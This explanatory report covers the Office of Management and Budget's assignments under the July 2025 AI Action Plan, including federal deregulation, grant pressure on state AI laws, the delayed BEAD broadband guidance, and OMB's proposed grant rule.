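# OMB's assignments in the July 2025 AI Action Plan and how it pursued them under Russell Vought

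## What did the Action Plan ask OMB to do, and what power did OMB have to do it?

"Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" (the Action Plan), which the White House published on 23 July 2025, is the Trump administration's main statement of federal policy on artificial intelligence (AI). It recommends steps for federal agencies under three pillars: faster innovation at home, more data centers and electric power, and American leadership in AI diplomacy and security abroad. It assigns many of the steps to the Commerce Department or the Pentagon, and a smaller group to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets, regulations, grant rules and management.

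The Action Plan names OMB under only four of its thirty headings, but two of OMB's tasks are very broad. One is to remove federal rules that hinder AI, and the other is to get agencies to consider a state's AI laws before they award money there.

### OMB's four levers

OMB works mostly through other agencies. Riccard, Brass and Schwemle (2023), in *Office of Management and Budget (OMB)*, an overview for Congress, trace it to the Bureau of the Budget of 1921 and describe two roles. OMB must carry out duties that Congress has written into law, but it also acts as the president's agent across the executive branch, and these roles can conflict.

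OMB exercises its power over regulation through its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA). President Clinton's 1993 Executive Order 12866 requires agencies to send OIRA their significant draft rules before publication. OIRA checks each draft against the president's policies, circulates it to other agencies and, for the most costly rules, examines the agency's analysis of costs and benefits. A rule can count as significant if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or if it raises novel issues arising from the president's priorities. AI is one of those priorities, so OIRA could plausibly require agencies to submit almost any AI rule for review.

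The independent regulatory commissions were outside this review until Trump included them by executive order in February 2025. Jeffrey Clark, then OIRA's acting head, gave them until 21 April to comply in full (Clark 2025, *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*). The change covers both formal rules and guidance documents from the Federal Communications Commission, the Federal Trade Commission, the Securities and Exchange Commission and others. The main exception is the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. OIRA still cannot repeal another agency's rule. The agency has to write the repeal itself, usually after taking public comment, and defend it in court if someone sues.

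Of OMB's powers, its control over grant rules matters most to the states. OMB writes the Uniform Guidance, a single set of rules on how agencies announce, award, monitor and end grants, and on which costs a recipient may charge. Agencies adopt the guidance in their own regulations, so a change by OMB reaches universities, charities and state governments. OMB proposed rewriting the guidance in May 2026. For discretionary grants, agency officials rather than OMB choose the recipients, within the limits of the statute that created the program. Where a statutory formula distributes the money, Congress has already decided who gets what, which leaves much less to influence.

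OMB also steers agencies through numbered memoranda. *OMB Memoranda*, a page on the federal chief information officers' website, describes these as instructions and implementation guidance for management priorities or legal requirements. The White House lists 42 issued between 20 January 2025 and 24 June 2026, three with AI in the title. OMB can issue and cancel them quickly. On 27 January 2025 it told agencies in a memo to pause grants and loans, and it rescinded the memo two days later. A memo binds agencies and affects companies and states only through the contracts and grants that agencies then offer them.

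Finally, OMB has power over the budget. It assembles the president's annual proposal, and once Congress has appropriated money, OMB "apportions" it, releasing it to agencies in legally binding installments. Riccard and colleagues describe a less visible tool, the apportionment footnote, which OMB can use to withhold money until an agency takes a specified action. OMB also issues guidance on how agencies use their discretion in directing funds to particular places and recipients. In *What You Should Know About Russ Vought, Trump's Shadow President* (2025), the ProPublica reporter Andy Kroll calls OMB the choke point for $7 trillion in federal spending.

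The Impoundment Control Act also limits OMB's power to withhold money. In January 2020 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, concluded that OMB had broken the act by using footnotes to withhold military aid to Ukraine for policy reasons. The same objection could apply if OMB froze money outright over a state's AI law. It probably would not apply if an agency gave a grant to one state instead of another, since the agency would still be spending the money.

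Russell Vought, OMB's director, also ran the office in Trump's first term and then founded the Center for Renewing America, a think tank whose plans for a second term included freezing billions in federal funds without congressional approval, according to Kroll's *Russell Vought, Trump's Shadow President* (2025). He returned to OMB in February 2025 and was still director on 6 November 2026, when Raw Story published *Mutiny threat looms over Trump's 'most dangerous' insider* (2026). The Action Plan assigns tasks to "OMB" and does not name him.

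### Where the Action Plan came from

Trump ordered the Action Plan on 23 January 2025 in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He gave three advisers 180 days to write it: his assistant for science and technology, his special advisor for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser. The order required them to coordinate with several other officials, including the OMB director, so Vought had a formal but secondary part in the drafting. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, none of them from OMB, signed the published document. On release day, one of the drafters wrote in Hyperdimensional's *America's AI Action Plan* that it was the product of months of research, writing and collaboration.

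In the same order, Trump gave OMB a firmer job. Its director had 60 days to revise two Biden-era memos on how agencies use and buy AI. Trump had already revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but the revocation did not deal with what agencies had done under that order, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains. OMB issued the replacement memos on 3 April 2025, ten days late. The White House credited OMB with this completed work in the Action Plan.

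### What makes a recommendation binding

The Action Plan lists its items under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions", so an agency head who ignored one would break no rule, though the president might object. The law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), describes the contents as nonbinding policy goals. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says the key proposals are only proposals and are limited to the tools the federal government already has. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the plan as "enacted", but that label doesn't make the recommendations law.

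Creating an obligation requires an instrument other than the Action Plan, such as an executive order, which binds the agencies under the president. The president signed three executive orders on the day the plan appeared, including one on ideological bias in the AI models that the government buys. His December 2025 order (Executive Order 14365) addressed state AI laws. OMB's director reviews the executive orders that agencies propose and can approve or disapprove them. Executive orders usually give outsiders no right to enforce them in court, and Executive Order 14179 contains a clause to that effect.

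OMB can issue a memo, either to carry out an executive order or on its own authority. OMB and other agencies can also write regulations, which can bind companies and grant recipients directly. Regulations normally take the longest, because the agency must publish a proposal, take comments and answer them. Congress had made one of OMB's tasks a legal duty years earlier, so OMB already had to do it without a new order, memo or regulation.

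### The tasks that name OMB

Six items in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) give OMB a part by name.

| Task | OMB's part | Who else |
|---|---|---|
| Identify, revise or repeal federal rules and guidance that unnecessarily hinder AI | Leads | All federal agencies |
| Have agencies consider a state's AI regulatory climate in funding decisions, and limit funding in some cases | Leads | Agencies with AI-related discretionary funding |
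| Issue the data-access regulations that a 2018 statistics law requires | Writes the regulations | Statistical agencies, as users of the data |
| Bring together agencies with major public services to pilot AI and use more of it | Convenes | Agencies with "High Impact Service Providers" |
| Create an AI procurement toolbox | Coordinates | The General Services Administration (GSA) manages it |
| Encourage responsible sharing of information on AI vulnerabilities | Coordinates | Defense, Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence lead |

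The deregulation task covers not only regulations but also memoranda, administrative orders, guidance documents, policy statements and agreements between agencies, some of which an agency can withdraw quickly. The White House tied the work to Executive Order 14192, Trump's earlier order that agencies drop ten rules for each new one. It also assigned the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to ask businesses and the public which federal rules get in the way. The scope of OMB's task depends heavily on the word "unnecessarily," but the text gives no test for it. OMB can press agencies and screen their drafts, but the agencies hold the legal power to change most of the rules.

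Under the task on state laws, agencies should consider a state's AI regulatory climate, a phrase the White House left undefined, and limit funding if the state's rules "may hinder the effectiveness of that funding or award". On a narrow reading, this applies only when a state law undermines a particular grant, such as a grant for AI tutoring in a state that has banned AI tutors. A broader reading could cover almost any strict AI law and almost any AI grant. The surrounding text supports both readings. The White House wrote that AI-related money should not go to states with burdensome AI rules that waste it, but also that Washington should not interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". The task applies only as far as existing law allows, which is an important limit when Congress has set a program's criteria itself.

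The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018 already required OMB to write the data-access regulations before the Action Plan recommended them. Under the act, the rules must let federal statistical agencies obtain other agencies' data by default and must expand secure access to the statistical agencies' own data. The White House implied that OMB still owed these rules in July 2025 when it recommended that OMB issue "the OMB regulations required" by the act. Its stated reason was to let statistical agencies make better use of AI while keeping confidential data safe.

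High Impact Service Providers are the parts of government that deal with the public on the largest scale or with the most at stake, such as the tax and Social Security agencies. OMB designates them, so it is well placed to convene them. GSA, which buys goods and services for the whole government, would run the procurement toolbox, a system from which any agency could choose among several AI models that meet privacy, data and transparency laws. Among other things, OMB would contribute its existing inventory of how agencies use AI, so that each agency can see what others have tried.

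OMB has its smallest role in vulnerability sharing. The Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence lead this work, in coordination with OMB, OSTP, the National Security Council and the Office of the National Cyber Director. They are to encourage "the responsible sharing of AI vulnerability information", meaning information about flaws in AI systems that attackers could exploit. The White House presented this as part of existing work under Executive Order 14306, a cybersecurity order of June 2025. OMB would most likely contribute through its influence over civilian agencies' security practices, since its memos already contain their yearly instructions for reporting on information security. A separate item, which has no assigned lead, calls for federal agencies to share known AI vulnerabilities with private companies through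 existing channels.

### Tasks without a named lead

Four more items have no lead agency in the text but land largely on OMB, with varying degrees of certainty.

- **Procurement guidelines on ideological bias.** The government should contract only with developers of frontier language models (the most advanced ones) who ensure that their systems are objective and free from "top-down ideological bias". Guidance on buying for the whole government is the job of an office inside OMB, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy.
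- **The Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer Council.** The White House wanted to formalize this group of agencies' AI chiefs as the main place to coordinate AI adoption. OMB had already written in its April 2025 memo on AI use that it would convene and chair such a council.
- **Staff access to frontier language models.** All agencies should ensure, as far as practicable, that employees whose work could benefit have both access and training. The text calls for a mandate, and short of a presidential order an OMB memo is the usual way to impose one on every agency at once.
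- **A talent exchange.** Agencies should be able to lend data scientists and software engineers to one another quickly. The case for OMB is weakest here, because the only body the text mentions is the Office of Personnel Management, which is to give input.

None of the ten items has a deadline or a measure of success, such as a number of rules to repeal, a sum of money to redirect or a share of employees who should have a language model by a given date. The introduction mentions "near-term execution" but is no more specific. The closest thing to a timetable in the document is for the Commerce Department, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation should hold meetings on AI evaluation at least twice a year. Executive Order 14179 had set limits of 60 and 180 days, so outsiders could see that OMB's memos were ten days late. They can also check whether OMB acted on the Action Plan, but the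 text gives them no target for judging whether it acted late or did too little.

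## Which federal rules has OMB removed, revised or written for AI?

OMB's clearest revision of AI rules came in April 2025, before the Action Plan, when it replaced two Biden-era memos on how agencies use and buy AI. OMB has pushed hard for deregulation in general, and some pending rules affect AI, but it is hard to trace any of them to OMB's AI task. OMB also had to write two regulations on access to federal data, and neither appears on the public lists from 2026.

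### What the task covers

The task covers seven kinds of document, from formal regulations to agreements between agencies, that "unnecessarily hinder AI development or deployment", according to the text AGORA reproduces. The list comes, in the same order, from the definition of a "regulation" in Trump's Executive Order 14192 of 31 January 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). That definition excludes rules on military, national security, homeland security, foreign affairs and immigration matters, and rules on an agency's own organization, management or personnel. The Action Plan asks only for work "consistent with" the order, so OMB could still pursue the excluded rules.

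The order also gives no test for "unnecessarily." Its numerical targets apply to the number and cost of rules, whether or not they concern AI.

### Ten rules out for each new one

Under the order, an agency that proposes or issues a new regulation must identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, unless the law prohibits this. The savings from those repeals must cover the new rule's cost. For fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025, the total cost of each agency's new rules, minus savings, had to be "significantly less than zero". Starting in fiscal year 2026, OMB's director sets a yearly limit on these costs for each agency. An agency also needs the director's written approval to issue a rule that isn't in the Unified Agenda, the government's published list of planned rules, unless the law requires otherwise.

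*Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* (Clark, 2025) set out how agencies should count new rules and repeals. A new rule or guidance document counts against an agency's limit only if it is significant, final and has a cost above zero. Any final action that saves money can count as an offset, however small, including a cut to a reporting form. Agencies can also count some withdrawn Biden-era proposals among their ten repeals, but not as savings.

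Suppose a department issues a significant rule on AI-controlled delivery robots that costs businesses $50 million a year. In return, it cuts eight reporting requirements that cost $2 million a year each, loosens an inspection rule to save $20 million a year, and withdraws a guidance document to save $4 million a year. The department now has its ten actions, none of which has to involve AI. But they save only $40 million a year, so it must find another $10 million.

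Savings that last one year are worth less than savings that continue. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* gives the example of a permanent rule that costs $200 million a year and a one-year delay that saves $200 million. The delay offsets the rule's cost only in the first year.

### How an agency repeals a rule

An agency usually needs a new rule to repeal an old one. An OMB official's slides, Rother's *Presumption of Data Access for Statistical Agencies and Units*, lay out the standard process for making a rule, which also applies to most repeals:

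1. The agency drafts a proposal and clears it internally.
2. OIRA reviews the draft if it is significant.
3. The agency publishes the proposal and takes public comments.
4. The agency considers the comments and drafts a final rule, which goes back to OIRA if it is significant.
5. The agency publishes the final rule. Congress can vote to overturn it.
6. Opponents can sue, and a court can strike down all or part of the rule.

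OMB can press an agency at several of these points through its reviews, the cost allowances and the Unified Agenda. But Congress usually gives authority over a subject, such as cars or medical devices, to a specific agency, so OMB itself can repeal little beyond its own memos and grant guidance.

OMB has tried to speed up deregulation. *Guidance Implementing the President's Memorandum Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* (Clark, May 2025) explained how agencies should check their rules against a list of court cases. A second memo followed on 21 October 2025, three months after the Action Plan. Under that memo, OIRA would normally finish reviewing a deregulatory action within 28 days, or 14 days if the old rule was "facially unlawful", according to a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, *Trump Administration Issues New Guidance to Boost Deregulatory Initiatives*. The previous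 limit was 90 days (Epstein Becker Green, *OIRA Memo on Agency Deregulation*).

The October memo also advises agencies to skip public comment for rules they consider unlawful, using the law's "good cause" exception. Beveridge & Diamond call this reading aggressive and novel, and expect more lawsuits. *White House sets new deadlines for Trump's deregulatory agenda*, from E&E News, reported that courts had repeatedly blocked the administration's proposals and agencies were missing their own deadlines when the memo appeared.

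The fastest track probably has limited use for AI. A vehicle standard that assumes a human driver may be outdated, but it is usually still lawful. To change it, the agency would need a factual record and, in most cases, public comment. As of 9 July 2026, the White House list of OMB memos had no 2026 title about deregulatory reviews or barriers to AI.

### OSTP asked the public what to change

OSTP carried out its part of the plan about two months after the plan's release. Its *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) appeared on 26 September with six questions and gave the public until 27 October to reply. OSTP asked which AI uses federal policy was holding back, and requested citations to the specific laws and rules responsible. The other four questions covered waivers and similar tools that agencies underuse, changes to rules that cannot accommodate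 AI, guidance that would clear up uncertainty, and obstacles inside organizations.

OSTP sorted the barriers into five categories.

| Category | What OSTP meant | Remedy or example |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory mismatch | A rule assumes human supervision or record-keeping, though its goal may not depend on either | Waivers, exemptions, pilot programs |
| Structural incompatibility | A law or rule requires a human decision-maker, or bars automated data practices, and allows no flexibility | New legislation or a comprehensive rewrite |
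| Lack of clarity | Existing law plausibly covers AI, but companies cannot tell how | Guidance, standards, stated enforcement priorities |
| Direct hindrance | A rule targets AI itself | Guidance that stops federal workers from using AI on their work computers |
| Organizational factors | An agency has flexibility but does not use it | Lack of awareness or of trained staff |

These categories come closest to defining "unnecessarily hinder". OSTP was especially interested in rules that serve important purposes but contain assumptions that do not fit AI. It also wrote that the benefits of AI could not come "through complete de-regulation", which is more cautious than the Action Plan's language about red tape. For most of the categories, the suggested remedy is milder than repeal. Where a statute is the obstacle, neither OMB nor the agency can remove it without Congress.

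Business and free-market groups, including the industry group TechNet (2025), were among those who replied to OSTP's request for information. Americans for Prosperity (2025), a conservative advocacy group, argued that rules from before modern AI can delay tools that would make government more efficient. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025) was more worried about new rules. It argued that technology-neutral laws already deal with most AI harms, and that the fixed cost of compliance keeps small firms out of the market. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) endorsed the Action Plan and complained about conflicting state laws, although OSTP had asked about federal ones.

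Searches turned up no official count of the replies or official account of what OSTP or OMB did with them. OSTP had said that it would not respond to individual replies and that they would not commit it to anything.

### What has changed since the Action Plan

When the plan came out, Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking Trump's AI Action Plan* described the tasks for OSTP and OMB as a major campaign to eliminate rules. OMB's accounts for fiscal year 2025, which cover deregulation as a whole, show 646 deregulatory actions, 5 regulatory ones and net savings of $211.8 billion, according to *OMB Final Accounting for 2025 Shows Incredible Regulatory Reduction Results* (Owens, 2026).

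These totals provide little information about AI. American Action Forum's *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026) counted about $1.1 trillion in net savings between October 2025 and early July 2026, nearly all of it from the repeal of the finding behind federal limits on cars' greenhouse gases. The think tank also counted 70 deregulatory rules and 11 regulatory ones, a ratio well below ten to one. It counts only published rules with a measurable economic effect, while the administration also includes less formal steps, such as letting airport passengers keep their shoes on.

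OIRA's *Introduction to the 2026 Regulatory Plan* (2026) covers energy, cars, household appliances, immigration and diversity programs but does not mention AI. This suggests that AI was not one of OIRA's main priorities. It is weak evidence about individual rules, because the introduction is short and the full agenda has more than 3,300 entries.

The rules under review at OIRA give a more detailed picture. A copy of *Executive Order Review Search Results* from 22 October 2026 lists 173 of them, and none has AI in its title. At least two could still matter for AI:

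- **Drones.** The Federal Aviation Administration sent OIRA a rule in July 2026 on drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. OSTP had named unmanned systems as a technology that existing safety standards fit poorly. Work on the drone rule began years before the Action Plan, however. A committee advising the agency reported on it in 2022, and Congress required the agency to propose it in a 2024 law. American Action Forum lists a cost of $2.5 million for the proposed version, so a rule that helps AI could end up on the "regulatory" side of the ten-for-one count.
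- **Hiring.** On 16 October 2026 OIRA received drafts from the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that would rescind the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines date from 1978 and apply to tests and other methods of choosing workers, which would include AI that screens applicants. The titles do not refer to AI or the Action Plan. A likelier origin is Trump's April 2025 order against "disparate impact" liability, meaning liability for practices that disadvantage a group without any intent to discriminate.

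The clearest example of a specific reversal linked to the Action Plan comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The plan calls for a review of the FTC's past orders, separately from OMB's task. In July 2025 the law firm Arnold & Porter predicted that the FTC would undo its settlement with Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce customer reviews. The FTC set aside the settlement order that December, citing the Action Plan. The order applied only to Rytr, so setting it aside did not repeal a general rule.

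### Is the review a good idea?

Supporters of deregulation have a reasonable case when a rule's wording works against its purpose. OSTP's best example is medical devices. Regulators designed the rules for products that change in occasional, separate updates, but an AI diagnostic tool may update continuously. If each change must go through the approval process for a new version, patients could be left with an older, less accurate tool. Reason Foundation's *A look at the White House's pro-innovation artificial intelligence 'action plan'* supports giving many agencies this kind of deregulatory mandate.

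The Center for Progressive Reform, which favors stronger regulation, objects to the order behind OMB's task. It argues that a cap on total regulation makes no sense when new industries, including AI firms, keep finding new ways to harm the public, and that new rules generally have to pass a cost-benefit test already. Clark's guidance partly addresses the worry that agencies will discard good rules to fill a quota, because agencies must still weigh benefits as well as costs when they deregulate. But the yearly allowance counts only costs, so an agency that keeps a costly but useful safeguard gets no credit for its benefits.

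The missing definition matters for rules such as the hiring guidelines, which call for an employer to justify a selection method that screens out one race or sex much more often than another. A company that sells hiring software could call this an unnecessary obstacle to AI, while a rejected applicant could call it the main protection against a biased system. The Action Plan gives OMB no way to choose between these views. The International Center for Law & Economics, which supports deregulation, opposes new AI rules partly on the grounds that older laws already cover the harms, but that argument gets weaker if agencies narrow how those laws apply.

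### The data regulations OMB had to write itself

The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2018 makes OMB, rather than another agency, responsible for writing the two data-access regulations.

"Presumption of accessibility" means that a federal agency must make its data available to the government's statistical agencies, such as the Census Bureau, when they need it to develop evidence. Rother describes two exceptions, which apply when another statute bans the sharing and leaves the agency no discretion, or when a statute specifically cites the presumption to override it. OMB's regulation must list the statutes that exempt agencies, set clear standards for complying with privacy law, and create a transparent process for handing over data on time. Congress wanted the list because agencies had been interpreting the same restrictions differently.

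Under "Expanding secure access," the statistical agencies are to give researchers and other approved users access to more of the data they already hold for developing evidence. The protections depend on how sensitive the data is.

Both regulations matter for AI because statistical agencies could use AI to link and analyze records that separate departments now hold. For example, the Action Plan asks the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau to study how AI affects jobs, and other agencies' records on wages or benefits could help. Neither regulation would give AI companies a general right to train models on confidential federal data.

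In October 2024, before the Action Plan, OMB issued a related regulation, *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units*. Often called the Trust Regulation, it is meant to protect public trust in official statistics. The regulations on presumption and secure access do not appear among the drafts under review at OIRA on 22 October 2026. OMB's *2026 Agenda of Federal Regulations*, which the Federal Register published in August 2026 under Vought's name, has one entry, the proposed grant rule.

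Neither list is conclusive. The agenda in the Federal Register is a partial version covering rules likely to affect many small organizations, as LeadingAge's *Federal Register Publication of the 2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda* explains, and the OIRA list would not include a draft that OMB was still writing. Still, almost eight years after Congress passed the law and fifteen months after the Action Plan, neither list showed any sign that OMB was close to issuing the two regulations.

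## Have states lost federal money because of their AI laws?

By the end of September 2026, the Commerce Department had not issued guidance identifying which states would lose federal broadband money over their AI laws, although Trump had ordered it to do so by March. Even so, Louisiana legislators withdrew three AI bills in spring 2026 after hearing that the state's broadband money was at risk. The Action Plan put OMB in charge of this work, but Trump's order gave it no part. Congress has also temporarily blocked a separate OMB rule that would give the administration more control over grants in general.

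### What the Action Plan asked agencies to do

The funding task covers "AI-related discretionary funding programs". That would include a competition among universities to host an AI research center and exclude Medicaid, which pays states by formula. Many programs are harder to classify. A grant for rural hospitals might pay for software that uses AI to read X-rays, and the White House did not explain whether that makes the grant AI-related. It also did not explain whether the task applies only to funding for a state's own government or also to funding for private universities and companies in the state.

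In these programs, agencies should "consider" a state's AI rules when they make funding decisions, which might take no more than a paragraph in the file. They should "limit" funding only if the rules may make the award less effective. "May" is a low standard, since the agency does not have to show that the law has harmed or will harm a project. "Limit" could mean a smaller award, a condition or a refusal. Courts can enforce the requirement to follow existing law, but the promise to respect "prudent" state laws is a much weaker constraint because the administration decides which laws are prudent.

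Three weeks before the plan appeared, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Senator Maria Cantwell, who opposed the moratorium, said it would make states choose between federal broadband money and regulating AI for ten years (Senate Commerce Committee, *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old*, 2025).

Route Fifty's *Trump's AI Action Plan targets states with 'burdensome' regulations* (2025) reported that opponents quickly called the funding task the same moratorium under a different name. That is somewhat unfair, because the plan has agencies decide grant by grant and within existing law. But it puts pressure on states in the same way, since a legislature that wants to keep its grants may not wait to see how an agency uses its discretion.

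Supporters are mainly worried about the number of state laws. Republican Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy wrote to the Commerce secretary that states enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, almost 50 percent more than the year before. Langworthy argued that a patchwork of state rules weakens the United States against China. A simpler argument is that if a state restricts the technology a grant is meant to promote, the money may achieve more elsewhere.

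Grace Gedye, an AI policy analyst at Consumer Reports, objected that states cannot tell which federal funds they would lose if the administration found their AI laws too burdensome, TechTarget reported. Reason Foundation, which likes the plan overall, noted that agencies could end up rewarding or penalizing states at their discretion.

### The December 2025 order

On 11 December 2025, Trump made part of the recommendation binding on agencies through the White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025). He gave Commerce 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. The list had to include any law that requires AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and any that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. Other laws count as onerous if they conflict with Trump's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. He cited Colorado's ban on "algorithmic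 discrimination" as an example of excessive regulation.

The list was meant to determine which states could get money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021. Commerce's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) runs it. States use BEAD mainly to extend internet networks to places without good service. They can spend what is left, known as non-deployment funds, on needs such as job training, telehealth, cybersecurity and digital literacy, according to StateScoop's *NTIA delays releasing guidance on how states can use 'nondeployment' BEAD funds*. About $21 billion was left in 2026, partly because the administration had told states to choose the cheapest bids.

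Trump also told agencies to look at their other grants. The two parts of the order differ from the Action Plan in several ways.

| | Action Plan | Order: BEAD | Order: other grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | AI-related discretionary funding | Non-deployment funds | All discretionary grant programs |
| Who acts | OMB with the agencies | Commerce, through NTIA | Each agency, consulting the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto |
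| What counts against a state | AI rules that may make the award less effective | A law on Commerce's list | A law that conflicts with the order's policy |
| Consequence | The agency limits funding | The state gets no non-deployment funds, as far as federal law allows | The agency determines whether it may require the state not to pass or enforce such a law |
| Deadline | None | 11 March 2026 | None |

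The order covers more money than the Action Plan because agencies must also assess grants that have nothing to do with AI. It also applies to state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy, even if they have no bearing on the grant's purpose. For grants other than BEAD, however, agencies only have to determine whether they may add a condition, and they are not required to add one.

A state that already has such a law could keep its grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant lasts. Trump separately asked his advisers to draft legislation that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI. The funding section has no such exceptions, so a state could in principle lose a grant over a child-safety law that the proposed legislation would not override.

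OMB's director appears only in a standard closing clause that preserves his budget, administrative and legislative functions. The adviser agencies must consult was David Sacks, not Vought. OMB could still have pursued the Action Plan's task through its own memos, but the three with AI in the title that the White House had listed by June 2026 cover how agencies use and buy AI, not grants to states. OMB may have pressed agencies informally, which would leave little public trace.

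### Commerce missed its deadlines

In February 2026 NTIA's chief of staff said the agency was trying to narrow the definition of an onerous law. In March NTIA postponed its guidance on the leftover money, and StateScoop reported that the agency wanted more time to review public comments. The 11 March deadline passed, and on 22 June Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom wrote in a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation, WLF (2026), that Commerce had published neither the list of laws nor the BEAD notice. The delay also held up the Federal Communications Commission, which was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models within 90 days of the list's publication.

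NTIA issued a notice on 3 September, but it covered only a new round of construction. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) explained that guidance on other uses was still to come and would also have to specify which states' AI laws disqualify them. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026) reported that NTIA said on 4 September it wanted a better idea of the new round's cost before issuing that guidance. The steps in the notice could take up to 277 days, or until about June 2027.

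Members of both parties want the money released. NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee in June to expect guidance "this summer" (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). Six senators, including two Republicans, were still asking for it on 30 September (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

The new construction round will reduce how much states could lose over their AI laws. Michael Santorelli of New York Law School estimated that the round could cost $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion, which would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion. The delay itself is not a penalty for regulating AI, because states with no AI laws were waiting for the same guidance as states with strict ones.

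### How states have responded

The clearest effect so far is in Louisiana, where legislators dropped three AI bills before any official list or guidance came out. State Senator Jay Luneau, a Democrat, gave up a bill on insurance companies' use of AI after learning that it put BEAD money at risk. Representative Vincent Cox, a Republican, withdrew two more. One would have protected musicians from commercial AI imitations of their voice or likeness, and the other would have required employers to disclose when they use AI automation. Governor Jeff Landry, also a Republican, had told Cox that Trump administration officials opposed the bills. "Our rural parishes need broadband," Cox said, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Louisiana AI Bills Halted After Trump White House Threatens BEAD Funding* (2026).

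Louisiana therefore lost the three bills but no federal money. None of the bills seems likely to have undermined a broadband project, so the Action Plan's test probably would not have covered them. It is unclear whether Commerce would have called them onerous under the order.

A Republican-led state was perhaps the most likely place for this to happen. In February 2026, Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI framework order* (2026) suggested that lawmakers aligned with the administration might take threats to withhold funding more seriously. Colorado also retreated, but under pressure from a lawsuit. Elon Musk's xAI sued in April 2026 to block the state's AI law, the Justice Department joined the case, and the state agreed to pause enforcement. Colorado lawmakers then advanced a narrower replacement, according to Jung.

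The threat has not stopped legislation elsewhere. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois now have on the most powerful AI models. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), a 1 December release from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, an industry group, described a year of expanding state regulation with support from both parties.

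California's dispute over its main BEAD grant, which concerns internet rules rather than AI, suggests how an agreement not to enforce a law might work. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom had until 1 November 2026 to accept $1.42 billion, on terms that would stop the state from enforcing its internet regulations for 14 years. California took the money but said it still wanted to enforce two sets of rules: net neutrality, which stops providers from favoring some internet traffic, and "carrier of last resort" duties, which require a phone company to serve everyone in its area (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). NTIA was not persuaded, according to the headline of *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026). A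 state with a disputed AI law could also accept a grant while contesting the condition, but it would risk having to pay the money back.

### OMB's proposed grant rule

OMB's own effort to change grants is much broader. On 29 May 2026 it published its proposed rule, *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026). Another 41 grant-making offices and agencies joined it, according to Brownstein's *"Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance" Proposed Rule Summary* (2026). OMB argues that oversight has not kept up with the growth of federal grants. It cites diversity programs, fraud in Minnesota and AI tools for censoring social media as examples of waste. The rule's executive summary does not mention state AI laws.

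OMB's proposed grants rule could still affect states that have AI laws. Political appointees would review every discretionary award before an agency issues it, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which opposes such reviews. The rule builds on Trump's August 2025 order on grants, under which discretionary awards should advance the president's policy priorities. Agencies could also terminate active awards when priorities shift, according to the American Institute of Biological Sciences' *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*.

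Suppose a state university applies for a federal grant to develop AI for detecting crop disease, and Commerce has listed one of the state's laws as onerous. An appointee could reject the application because funding that state would not advance the president's AI policy. If the university already had the grant when Commerce published its list, the agency could try to end it by citing a change in priorities. Neither step would require a rule that mentions state AI laws, and the university might never learn the real reason. FAS wants any such review to have published criteria, a time limit and a written explanation.

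The rule would also turn OMB's grant guidance, which agencies now adopt one by one, into a binding regulation. OMB's future changes would then take effect across the government, according to Greenberg Traurig's *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements* (2026). That would make it easier for OMB to add a condition about state AI laws, though it would still need legal authority to impose it.

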